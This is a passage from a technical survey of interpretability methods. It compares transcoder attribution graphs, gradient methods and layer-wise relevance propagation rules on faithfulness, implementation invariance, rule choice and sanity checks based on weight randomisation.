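Interventions test whether the graph predicts the behaviour of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the size of these changes and the graph's influences was 0.72. This comparison ignored the sign of each change, so it does not show whether the graphs predict the direction of the changes. A feature's influence also predicted the effect of its removal on the output better than its activation or direct edge did.

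For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would suggest 92.

Direct edges were almost certain to pass these tests because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed, so each intervention repeated the linear calculation behind the edge. Only later effects, such as the first feature's effect on a third, test anything new. The researchers also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, rather than to zero, to change the model's answer, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

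In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, so the graph is most reliable over short distances. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators partly explain why the sizes of the effects diverged so much.

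### Comparison with gradients

Ameisen and colleagues did not compare their graphs with graphs built from ordinary gradients. Later work comes closer to this comparison but mostly changes the nodes rather than how the edges are computed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) builds graphs from the most active neurons, using RelP for the edges, and compares them with transcoder graphs on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another family of transcoders did not.

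In a different test, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear correction per layer and obtained a neuron-based replacement model whose predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoder version's were. The transcoders still reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, so part of what they learn may improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the derivatives of the transcoders with those of the MLP layers they replace. A transcoder can reconstruct a layer's output well without matching its derivatives, because two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes there. The agreement they found came mainly from neuron features, whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron. The derivatives of other features did not match the layer's. This comparison tests single layers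 rather than whole graphs, but it identifies nodes whose edges may predict interventions poorly.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) computes edges differently from Ameisen and colleagues, using relevance propagation through the original MLP layers. Its edges therefore include indirect effects that Ameisen and colleagues represent through other nodes. Its graphs show the difference between two versions of a model, so they are hard to compare with graphs of a single model.

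### Retraining, prompts and pruning

A second transcoder trained on the same model may learn different features, which would give the graph different nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points and counted the features with a close match in another run. About 9,800 features recurred in a transcoder with 32,000, but only about 22,000 did in one with a million, and these accounted for 13.7% of all feature activations. Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in the smaller transcoder and 48% in the larger one.

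This instability may be less serious for groups of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and found that features which rarely recur across runs still lie in subspaces that recur. Two runs may use different directions to describe the same region of activation space. If transcoders behave the same way, an analyst could trust a group of related nodes more than any single node. Ameisen and colleagues already group similar features by hand to make their graphs readable.

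No published test appears to measure how a graph changes when someone paraphrases the prompt. The nearest evidence comes from *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which reports graphs for 100 different prompts per concept. The graphs explain the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the model's activations. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the rest of the graph varied. This shared core across different prompts is encouraging, but it doesn't measure stability under rewording.

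Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, which is a reason to expect some variation. Credit can also shift abruptly when a feature's input falls just below the threshold, because the feature's activation drops to zero and the error node takes over its contribution, even though little has changed in the original model.

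Pruning settings affect the resulting circuit even when the prompt, the transcoder and the full graph stay the same. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each graph in nine ways, including strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges and the reverse. On Gemma 2 2B, two of the resulting circuits shared on average only 33% of the edges that appeared in either. Parekh proposes keeping the edges that survive every setting. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the nodes of these consensus circuits produced 57% of the effect of patching all the nodes that survived any setting, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes. The consensus therefore retains important nodes, but it is stable only across the settings the analyst chose.

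### Steps that a transcoder can skip

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every MLP output and still misrepresent how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this on a hand-built two-layer network. The first layer determines whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the second checks that both are true. The transcoder reconstructed the outputs perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly.

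The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. Writing equally strongly to four layers therefore incurs roughly twice the penalty of writing to one, rather than four times. Extending an early feature to more layers can add less to the penalty than activating a new one later.

The research team's post on LessWrong reports a possible case in Gemma 2 2B, which completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The graph from cross-layer transcoders led almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation. The team says it can't tell which account is correct, because nobody knows the model's true circuit.

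### Error nodes and unexplained attention

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches them. When a model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. Error nodes can also be essential to the computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

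The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, because they hold attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that attention went there because the word followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leads from the letter B to the answer B without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so a graph can pass those tests even though it omits this part of the mechanism.

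By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the model's answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features that would otherwise lead the model to say it can't answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

Changing the model can narrow the attention gap. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further so that each token attends to fewer others. Across ten pruned graphs, the retrained GPT-2 used 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than the ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution between features. The resulting graphs describe the retrained model, whose mechanisms may differ from those of the original.

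## When scores depend on how the network is written and which rules are chosen

Unlike the gradient, propagation scores depend on how the network arranges its operations and on the rules the analyst picks for each layer. They can therefore change even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

### One function, several networks

Sundararajan and colleagues made implementation invariance one of their two basic axioms for attribution. They argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, a task that doesn't involve how the network was built. The chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate values in the calculation, but LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with ratios over a finite step, for which the chain rule doesn't generally hold.

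The maximum of two non-negative numbers shows how large the effect can be. Besides the earlier network with three hidden neurons, two shorter ones compute it:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At (1.01, 1.00), the output of the first short network is 1.00 from x₂ plus 0.01 from the hidden neuron. The positive-only rule assigns the 1.00 to x₂. It assigns the neuron's 0.01 to x₁, because x₂ contributed negatively to the neuron. In the second short network, the hidden neuron is off, so the rule assigns the whole output to x₁.

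| Network | Positive-only rule | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden neurons | 0.51 and 0.50 | 1.01 and 0 |
| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.01 and 1.00 | 1.01 and 0 |
| x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 1.01 and 0 | 1.01 and 0 |

All three positive-only attributions conserve relevance and barely change if the two inputs swap values, so the analyst can't use conservation or stability to decide which one to believe.

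For this function, the γ-rule cannot provide both kinds of robustness at once. At γ = 0, the rule is LRP-0, which gives scores of 1.01 and 0 for every version of the network, but these scores jump at the tie. At γ = 1, the scores no longer jump, but they depend on how the network is written, changing from 0.51 and 0.50 for the three-neuron network to 0.02 and 0.99 for the first short one.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a different pair of equivalent networks:

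f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both f and g output 1 at (3, 1). Suppose the analyst uses LRP-0 and spreads each bias's share of the relevance over the inputs in proportion to their contributions. In f, the outer neuron receives 3 and −1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. In g, it receives 2 and −1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

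This counterexample depends on how LRP treats the biases. If each bias keeps its own share, LRP-0 equals gradient × input and gives 3 and −1 for both. The survey by Sarpong and Commey lists LRP as implementation invariant under its "standard rules". That is true of LRP-0 in this form, but not of the γ-rule or the positive-only rule.

An input that has no effect at all can also receive relevance. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out that someone could build an equivalent network in which relevance reaches parts of an image that are disconnected from the output. A small case is

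f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

For non-negative inputs, this equals x₁. At (1, 1), the positive-only rule assigns the whole output of 1 to the first neuron and then splits it equally between the two inputs, so x₂ gets a score of 0.5.

Such differences could arise by accident. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an architecture often has more freedom than it needs to represent the function, so training may produce one version or another depending on the starting weights.

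### The order of multiplication in transformers

You et al. found the same weakness in the half rule that AttnLRP applies to products. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which is then split equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each factor, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole output. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 8 to each.

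Attention without a softmax gives the same output whether the network multiplies the queries by the keys first or the keys by the values first. You et al. built both versions with shared weights and trained them on 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits, reaching about 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP maps from the two versions had an average correlation of 0.79, compared with 1.0 for Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out.

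Although Integrated Gradients was invariant, it was not accurate. Its maps had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP's had 0.07 in one version and −0.07 in the other. The −0.37 is hard to interpret because the researchers scaled each map to sum to 1. If a map's total is negative, this scaling reverses the sign of every score and therefore the sign of the correlation.

Ordinary attention has a softmax between its two multiplications, which prevents regrouping them. For that case, You et al. tested which treatment of attention agrees best with leave-one-out. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on short film reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB. For leave-one-out, they hid one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. They also ran removal tests in both orders, using blocks of 16 tokens for IMDB. In the table, a higher removal score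 is better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP, frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, freezing attention more than doubled the correlation, but on IMDB it made almost no difference. The removal test reverses the ranking of the two versions of LRP on SST. On IMDB, leave-one-out scores less than half as high as either version on the removal test. Leave-one-out considers each token alone, while the removal test takes away many together, so doing well on one test doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

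You and colleagues then froze attention in only some of the layers. On SST, freezing the tenth layer alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Freezing layers 7 to 12 raised it to 0.55, slightly higher than freezing all twelve. They conclude that sending relevance through the softmax does the most harm in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results support this less well. Freezing the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from freezing the first seven to nine layers.

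You et al. suspect that the softmax rule is at fault because it uses the slope at the current match scores, which can miss the effect of removing a token completely. But freezing attention also removes the equal split between values and attention weights, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The study covers one language model and one small attention network, and leaves out gradient × input and SmoothGrad. Hiding a token may also create an input unlike the training data. They propose no remedy.

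### Shifting the inputs

A change in the data format can alter the scores too. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two digit classifiers with the same weights. One read pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. If m is the shift added to every image, w a first-layer neuron's weights and b₁ its original bias, the second network uses

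b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

This cancels the shift, so both networks have the same activations, gradients and predictions for each image.

Suppose a single neuron computes y = 2x, with x = 0.8. The output and gradient × input are both 1.6. If we shift the input by −1, to −0.2, and change the neuron to y = 2x + 2, the output is still 1.6, but gradient × input is now −0.4.

In the experiment, the raw gradient maps stayed the same, while those from gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. SmoothGrad maps changed only when those of the method being averaged did. Integrated Gradients maps with a black-image baseline did not change, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data. In the one-neuron example, the baseline −1 gives 2 · (−0.2 + 1) = 1.6, as before.

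The black baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. They also used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, which made a cat appear in the attribution map of a digit. Only PatternAttribution, a propagation method that takes its reference from how the training data vary, withstood both. For Integrated Gradients, adding the same pattern to the baseline would restore the original scores, because both ends of the path would move together. These shifts therefore don't favor gradients over propagation in general. A method withstands them if it ignores the input's absolute value or uses a reference that moves with the data.

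### Merging layers before explaining them

Researchers often rewrite a network in a standard form before running LRP. They usually target batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed scaling and shift once training ends, so neighbouring linear layers can absorb it. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) merges each normalisation layer with the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer before applying LRP.

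Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the formulas for several architectures. If a linear layer with weights w and bias b comes just before the normalisation, the merged layer has

w_new = s · w

b_new = s · (b − μ) + c, where s = g / √(v + ε)

Here μ and v are the stored mean and variance, g and c the learned scale and shift, and ε a small constant.

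Merging a normalisation layer into the linear layer before it can reverse an explanation. Suppose the linear layer computes z = x₁ − 2x₂ and the normalisation multiplies z by −1. At (1, 1), z is −1 and the output is 1. With separate layers, the positive-only rule passes the relevance of 1 back to z, then assigns all of it to x₁, the only positive contributor to z. The merged layer computes −x₁ + 2x₂, so the rule assigns all the relevance to x₂. Gradient × input gives −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂ in both cases, so with separate layers the rule assigns all the relevance to the input that lowers the output.

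In VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, normalisation directly follows a linear layer, so merging the two is simple. DenseNet puts a ReLU between the normalisation and the next convolution, and passes activations to many later blocks. Pahde and colleagues swap the order of the normalisation and the ReLU, adjust the ReLU's threshold, and then merge the normalisation into the convolution. They report that merging generally helped on all the architectures they tested, although the benefit depended on which aspect of quality they measured.

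This reply works only for neighbouring linear operations. It does not determine which version of the maximum network to use or the order in a product. You et al. add that transformers use layer normalisation, which depends on the current input, so no fixed linear layer can absorb it.

### When the mechanism justifies a difference

Pahde and colleagues also describe LRP as a form of message passing, which depends on a network's structure by design. On this view, two networks that reach the same answer in different ways should have different explanations, so LRP's lack of implementation invariance is not a defect.

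The maximum networks partly support this. Removing the hidden neuron from x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1.01, 1.00) lowers the output by 0.01, while removing the neuron that adds the inputs in the three-neuron version lowers it by 1.005. These neurons affect the output by different amounts, so their scores should differ. But in every version, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.01 and setting x₂ to zero leaves it unchanged. If the input scores describe the inputs' effects on the output, a different mechanism is no reason for those scores to change between versions.

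The other cases are harder to defend this way. In the product 2 · 3 · 4, setting any factor or either intermediate product to zero removes the whole output. Nothing in the computation makes the last factor twice as important as the others. In the normalisation example, the separate and merged layers hold the same quantity with opposite signs, and this sign change alone moves all the relevance from one input to the other.

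An analyst who appeals to the mechanism should therefore be able to name an intervention that affects the two networks differently. This objection applies less to methods such as RelP, because researchers can check the scores by patching.

### Choosing the rules

Even for a fixed network, LRP can be configured in many ways. Choosing one of six values of γ for each of 16 layers gives about 2.8 trillion combinations.

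*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* tests attribution methods on grids of photographs, measuring how much of the positive attribution falls on the photograph of the class in question. LRP did best of all the methods on VGG19 and ResNet152 when it used the positive-only rule in nearly all the convolutional layers, but its performance was highly sensitive to γ. The test counts only positive scores, which probably favours a rule that follows only positive contributions.

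Gradient methods also improved with tuning. Blurring the finished maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input made both much better at locating the right photograph on VGG19, but it did not systematically improve gradient × input on networks with batch normalisation. A difference in scores between carefully chosen LRP rules and an untuned gradient method may therefore come as much from the tuning as from the methods.

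Using the same measures to choose rules and to compare methods also risks circularity. If a researcher picks the rule that does best on a removal test and then reports its score on that test, the score will tend to be too high. Pahde and colleagues use one set of measures for both purposes, and they acknowledge that such measures partly conflict.

In the layer experiment by You and colleagues, removal scores on SST ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across 33 ways of freezing attention, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. Freezing every layer except the first scored highest, while freezing all twelve scored 0.79. A researcher who reported only the highest score would give 0.98 for LRP, although some of its lead over the other settings may be due to chance. One who chose the setting by correlation with leave-one-out would instead freeze layers 7 to 12, which had a removal score of 0.77.

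The comparison would be fairer if researchers chose the rules on one set of inputs and reported results on another, preferably with a different measure. They would also need to tune the baselines and noise levels of the gradient methods in the same way.

### Rules as reference flows

A theory that singled out one rule would make the search unnecessary. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) derives the main rules from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible.

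They treat relevance as a flow along the edges of the computation graph. Many flows from the output to the inputs satisfy conservation. To select one, the analyst supplies a reference flow ρ, a number for each edge taken from the forward pass, and turns it into fractions:

Kⱼₖ = ρⱼₖ / Σᵢ ρᵢₖ

Here ρⱼₖ is the reference for the edge from node j to node k, and the sum covers all the nodes that feed k. The best flow is the one whose own fractions are closest to these. Gibaru and Nyiri measure closeness by relative entropy, which is zero when the fractions match. They prove that exactly one conserving flow reaches zero:

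Rⱼ←ₖ = Kⱼₖ · Rₖ

This is ordinary LRP. Using the signed contributions aⱼwⱼₖ as the reference gives LRP-0, using only the positive contributions gives the positive-only rule, and using a weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions gives the αβ-rule.

The theory barely narrows the choice of rules. The minimum is always zero, so every rule that divides relevance by such fractions is optimal for its own reference. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem "does not select a canonical reference" and does not guarantee faithfulness.

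It does exclude rules that fail to conserve relevance, including R-LRP, which they proposed earlier. Their corrected αβ-rule conserves relevance even at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign, by assigning all of the relevance to those contributions.

They also derive a new rule by comparing the flow with the reference edge by edge, instead of comparing fractions at each node. In one example, an input feeds two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The positive-only rule sends 4 through the first neuron. The new rule also uses the two edges from the input, which are equal, and sends 3.33. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's function unchanged. The positive-only rule still sends 4, but the new rule now sends 4.29, so its result depends on an implementation detail that does not affect the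 older rule.

Experiments narrow the choice of rules more than the theory does. Gibaru and Nyiri added extremely faint noise to 40 photographs and compared the maps for VGG-16. The LRP-0 maps, which equal gradient × input on this network, typically changed by 1.5%, while those from three other rules changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. In a removal test on 200 photographs, LRP-0 scored 0.053, barely better than removal in a random order.

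The positive-only rule and the corrected αβ-rule both scored 0.431 on the removal test, even though the positive-only rule gave no pixel a negative score and 20% of the relevance in the αβ-rule's maps was negative. The test therefore could not show whether any pixel counted against the predicted class.

The ranking of rules also changed with the network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden values can be negative, the positive-only rule typically lost 45% of the output. A corrected version scored 0.216 on the removal test, no better than LRP-0. The best rule, at 0.249, gives more weight to positive contributions at more active neurons. On VGG-16, that rule had scored slightly below the positive-only rule.

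## When stable scores stop reflecting the model

An attribution map may be stable because the network responds steadily, or because the method ignores part of the network. In the extreme case, the method returns the same map for every input. Critics of propagation argue that some of its most stable rules have a milder form of this problem, because the last layers of a classifier, which decide between the classes, have almost no effect on the map.

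### Replacing the learned weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test. The tester computes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces learned weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the two maps look alike, the method can't help debug the network, because it would give much the same map for a network that had learned nothing.

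In the main version, cascading randomisation, the tester starts with the layer nearest the output and randomises one more layer or block at each step. Another version randomises a single layer and keeps the rest. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95% of the training examples. A network trained this way has memorised its labels and does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

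Randomising the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 and several small networks changed the gradient maps substantially but hardly changed those from guided backpropagation. With gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, because both methods multiply by the image. The rank correlation between their absolute scores and those from the trained network stayed high, but the correlation for signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The verdict on these two methods can therefore depend on whether the tester keeps the signs.

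Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. So if a map seems to highlight the right object, that is weak evidence that the map describes the classifier.

### Which propagation methods failed

These tests left out the positive-only rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested it along with many other methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small photographs, using 200 images. They also confirmed that a bug in the earlier code for guided backpropagation had kept its maps identical even when early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still did not depend on the later layers.

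| Result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Failed | αβ-rule (including positive-only), deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad |
| Passed | DeepLIFT, LRP-0 |

Some of the failures are related, because deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation both use the positive-only rule in hidden layers. LRP-0 passed, but it counts as a gradient method here because it matches gradient × input on such networks.

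Sixt and colleagues also left the network intact and changed only the class to explain. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The methods that ignored later layers scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, they scaled the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to the same range, and the absolute differences between them added up to only 0.00037.

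They also traced where the information disappears. At a chosen layer, they replaced the relevance with random numbers and continued the backward pass. They repeated this with different random numbers and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A value near 1 means that the layers above have almost no influence on the shape of the map. Nearly all the failing methods reached at least 0.99. With the positive-only rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

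Cosine similarity can exaggerate the agreement between smooth, non-negative maps. For example, the scores (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although they rank the inputs in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, although the top 10% of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, which is close to chance. This is a reason to be cautious about a similarity of 0.99, but much less so about 0.999999. It does not affect the class test, which did not use cosine similarity.

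### Why the map forgets the class

Under the positive-only rule, each layer passes relevance down by a matrix of non-negative fractions. Suppose that every layer has two nodes and uses the same matrix:

A = [0.6 0.4; 0.3 0.7]

The first row means the first node sends 60% of its relevance to the first node below and 40% to the second. The second row gives the fractions for the second node. The relevance starts as (1, 0) when the analyst explains "cat" and as (0, 1) for "dog".

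| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Difference per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.300, 0.700) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.480, 0.520) | (0.390, 0.610) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) | 0.0024 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, the gap between the first entries of the two rows. After five layers, the difference is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. Both maps approach (3/7, 4/7), the only division the matrix leaves unchanged.

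The same contraction damps noise. If a disturbance changes the starting relevance from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), the difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.00024 after five layers. A change of class goes through the same arithmetic, so a rule that removes noise in this way also removes the difference between classes.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for long products of non-negative matrices. As the number of matrices grows, the product approaches rank one, meaning that it takes the form

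C = cγᵀ

Here c and γ are fixed vectors. For any starting relevance v, the result is Cv = c(γᵀv), where γᵀv is a single number, so v can change the size of the map and sometimes its sign, but not its pattern. The columns of the product lie inside the cone formed by the earlier columns, and this cone narrows with every multiplication.

The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. It describes an infinite product, so how far a real network converges has to be measured. Convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, so convergence is local at first, and the class can still affect how bright each region is after it stops affecting the detail within the region.

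Skip connections slow the convergence but don't prevent it, since the maps for ResNet-50 converged too. If half the relevance bypasses each layer in the example, the factor rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and the difference after five layers is 0.116.

Changes near the input do not shrink in the same way. If the last of the five matrices has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) instead, both classes end with about (0.84, 0.16). The early layers, which respond largely to edges and textures, therefore determine most of the map. This may be why Dombrowski and colleagues could redraw positive-only maps with barely visible changes to a photograph, even though such maps can be insensitive to the class.

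Guided backpropagation fails for another reason. It discards negative values during the backward pass, so that pass is not a product of fixed matrices. Earlier theoretical work cited by Sixt and colleagues found that the method tends to reconstruct the input image.

### Flaws in the randomisation test

Several of LRP's inventors responded to the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They first measured faithfulness by replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this measure, but the randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

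Their first explanation is that the test rewards noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise with variance 1, the expected covariance is zero. With c = 0.01, the factor is then about 0.005, almost the best possible result for a test that rewards low similarity. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so they may pass partly for that reason. A tester can't separate the effect of the random weights from the noise that the method would have produced anyway.

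Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map gives that patch a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times those of another group of equal size, and the next layer has random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

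Skip connections preserve even more of a network's behaviour when a layer is randomised. Binder, Weber and colleagues randomised one convolution near the output of a ResNet-34, and the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A large change in the maps would have been wrong, since the network's behaviour had changed little.

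They accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all, but object to ranking methods by their similarity scores. Sarpong and Commey also call such checks necessary but not sufficient. The result can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed a modified check.

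The reply weakens the evidence from random weights much more than the evidence from changing the class. In the cat-and-dog example, the network kept all its learned weights, and the two maps were still almost the same. Some overlap is reasonable because both classes depend on the same early features, but maps this similar can't show which animal supports which label.

The good results in removal tests don't show that a map reflects the model either. Most photographs in these tests show one main object, so a map that highlights this object for every class will still mark pixels whose removal lowers the correct class's score. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the lack of competing objects in standard datasets is one reason researchers were slow to notice the problem.

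### Rules that keep negative contributions

The rank-one theorem needs non-negative matrices, so the most direct remedy is to let relevance change sign. In DeepLIFT, negative weights can turn positive relevance into negative relevance and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange and propagated the two kinds separately, DeepLIFT converged too. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that the standard version's attributions change when the model's weights are randomized.

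But DeepLIFT can lose the stability that made propagation attractive. In a ReLU network without biases, its Rescale rule with a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient × input, so it has the same jumps. LRP-0, the other method that passed, has them too.

The αβ-rule uses negative contributions, but this does not necessarily keep its maps from converging. With the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, the maps still converged on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Values of α and β high enough to avoid convergence produced rather noisy maps. With β = 4, a neuron can pass on up to nine times the absolute relevance it receives.

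The γ-rule lies between these extremes. Suppose that a neuron has contributions of 3 and −2, and its neighbour has −2 and 3. With γ = 1, the fractions they pass on are

[1.5 −0.5; −0.5 1.5]

The gap between the first entries is now 2, so a difference between two classes doubles at each layer and is 32 times as large after five layers. A disturbance in the starting relevance grows by the same factor. In this example, the positive-only rule would send all of each neuron's relevance to its one positive contributor, so differences would neither grow nor shrink. The theorem excludes this case. In wider layers, where neurons share many positive contributors, a large γ makes differences shrink again.

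An analyst who wants both properties therefore needs a γ small enough to preserve differences between classes but large enough to control cancellation. The theorem does not give that value, which may differ between networks or layers.

### Different rules at different depths

A common compromise uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below, so that the relevance already depends on the class when the contraction starts.

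On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, this made the maps respond to random weights. However, Sixt and colleagues found that mainly the brightness of whole regions changed, while the pattern of edges within each region stayed the same. Such a map might show that the dog's side of the photograph supports "dog", but not which details of the dog matter.

The compromise worked less well on ResNet-50, where the maps still converged globally. That network averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, so the backward pass sends the same gradient to every position. The convolutions below the averaging act on only a 7 by 7 grid, where a few steps mix most of the image.

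This approach is also somewhat less stable. The rule used in the lower layers keeps the fine pattern steady, but jumps in the LRP-0 scores can still change the brightness of whole regions.

### Explaining the difference between two classes

Contrastive methods keep the stable rule but change what the analyst explains. One version of contrastive LRP computes a map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, then scales both to the same total. It subtracts the second map from the first, which cancels whatever the two share.

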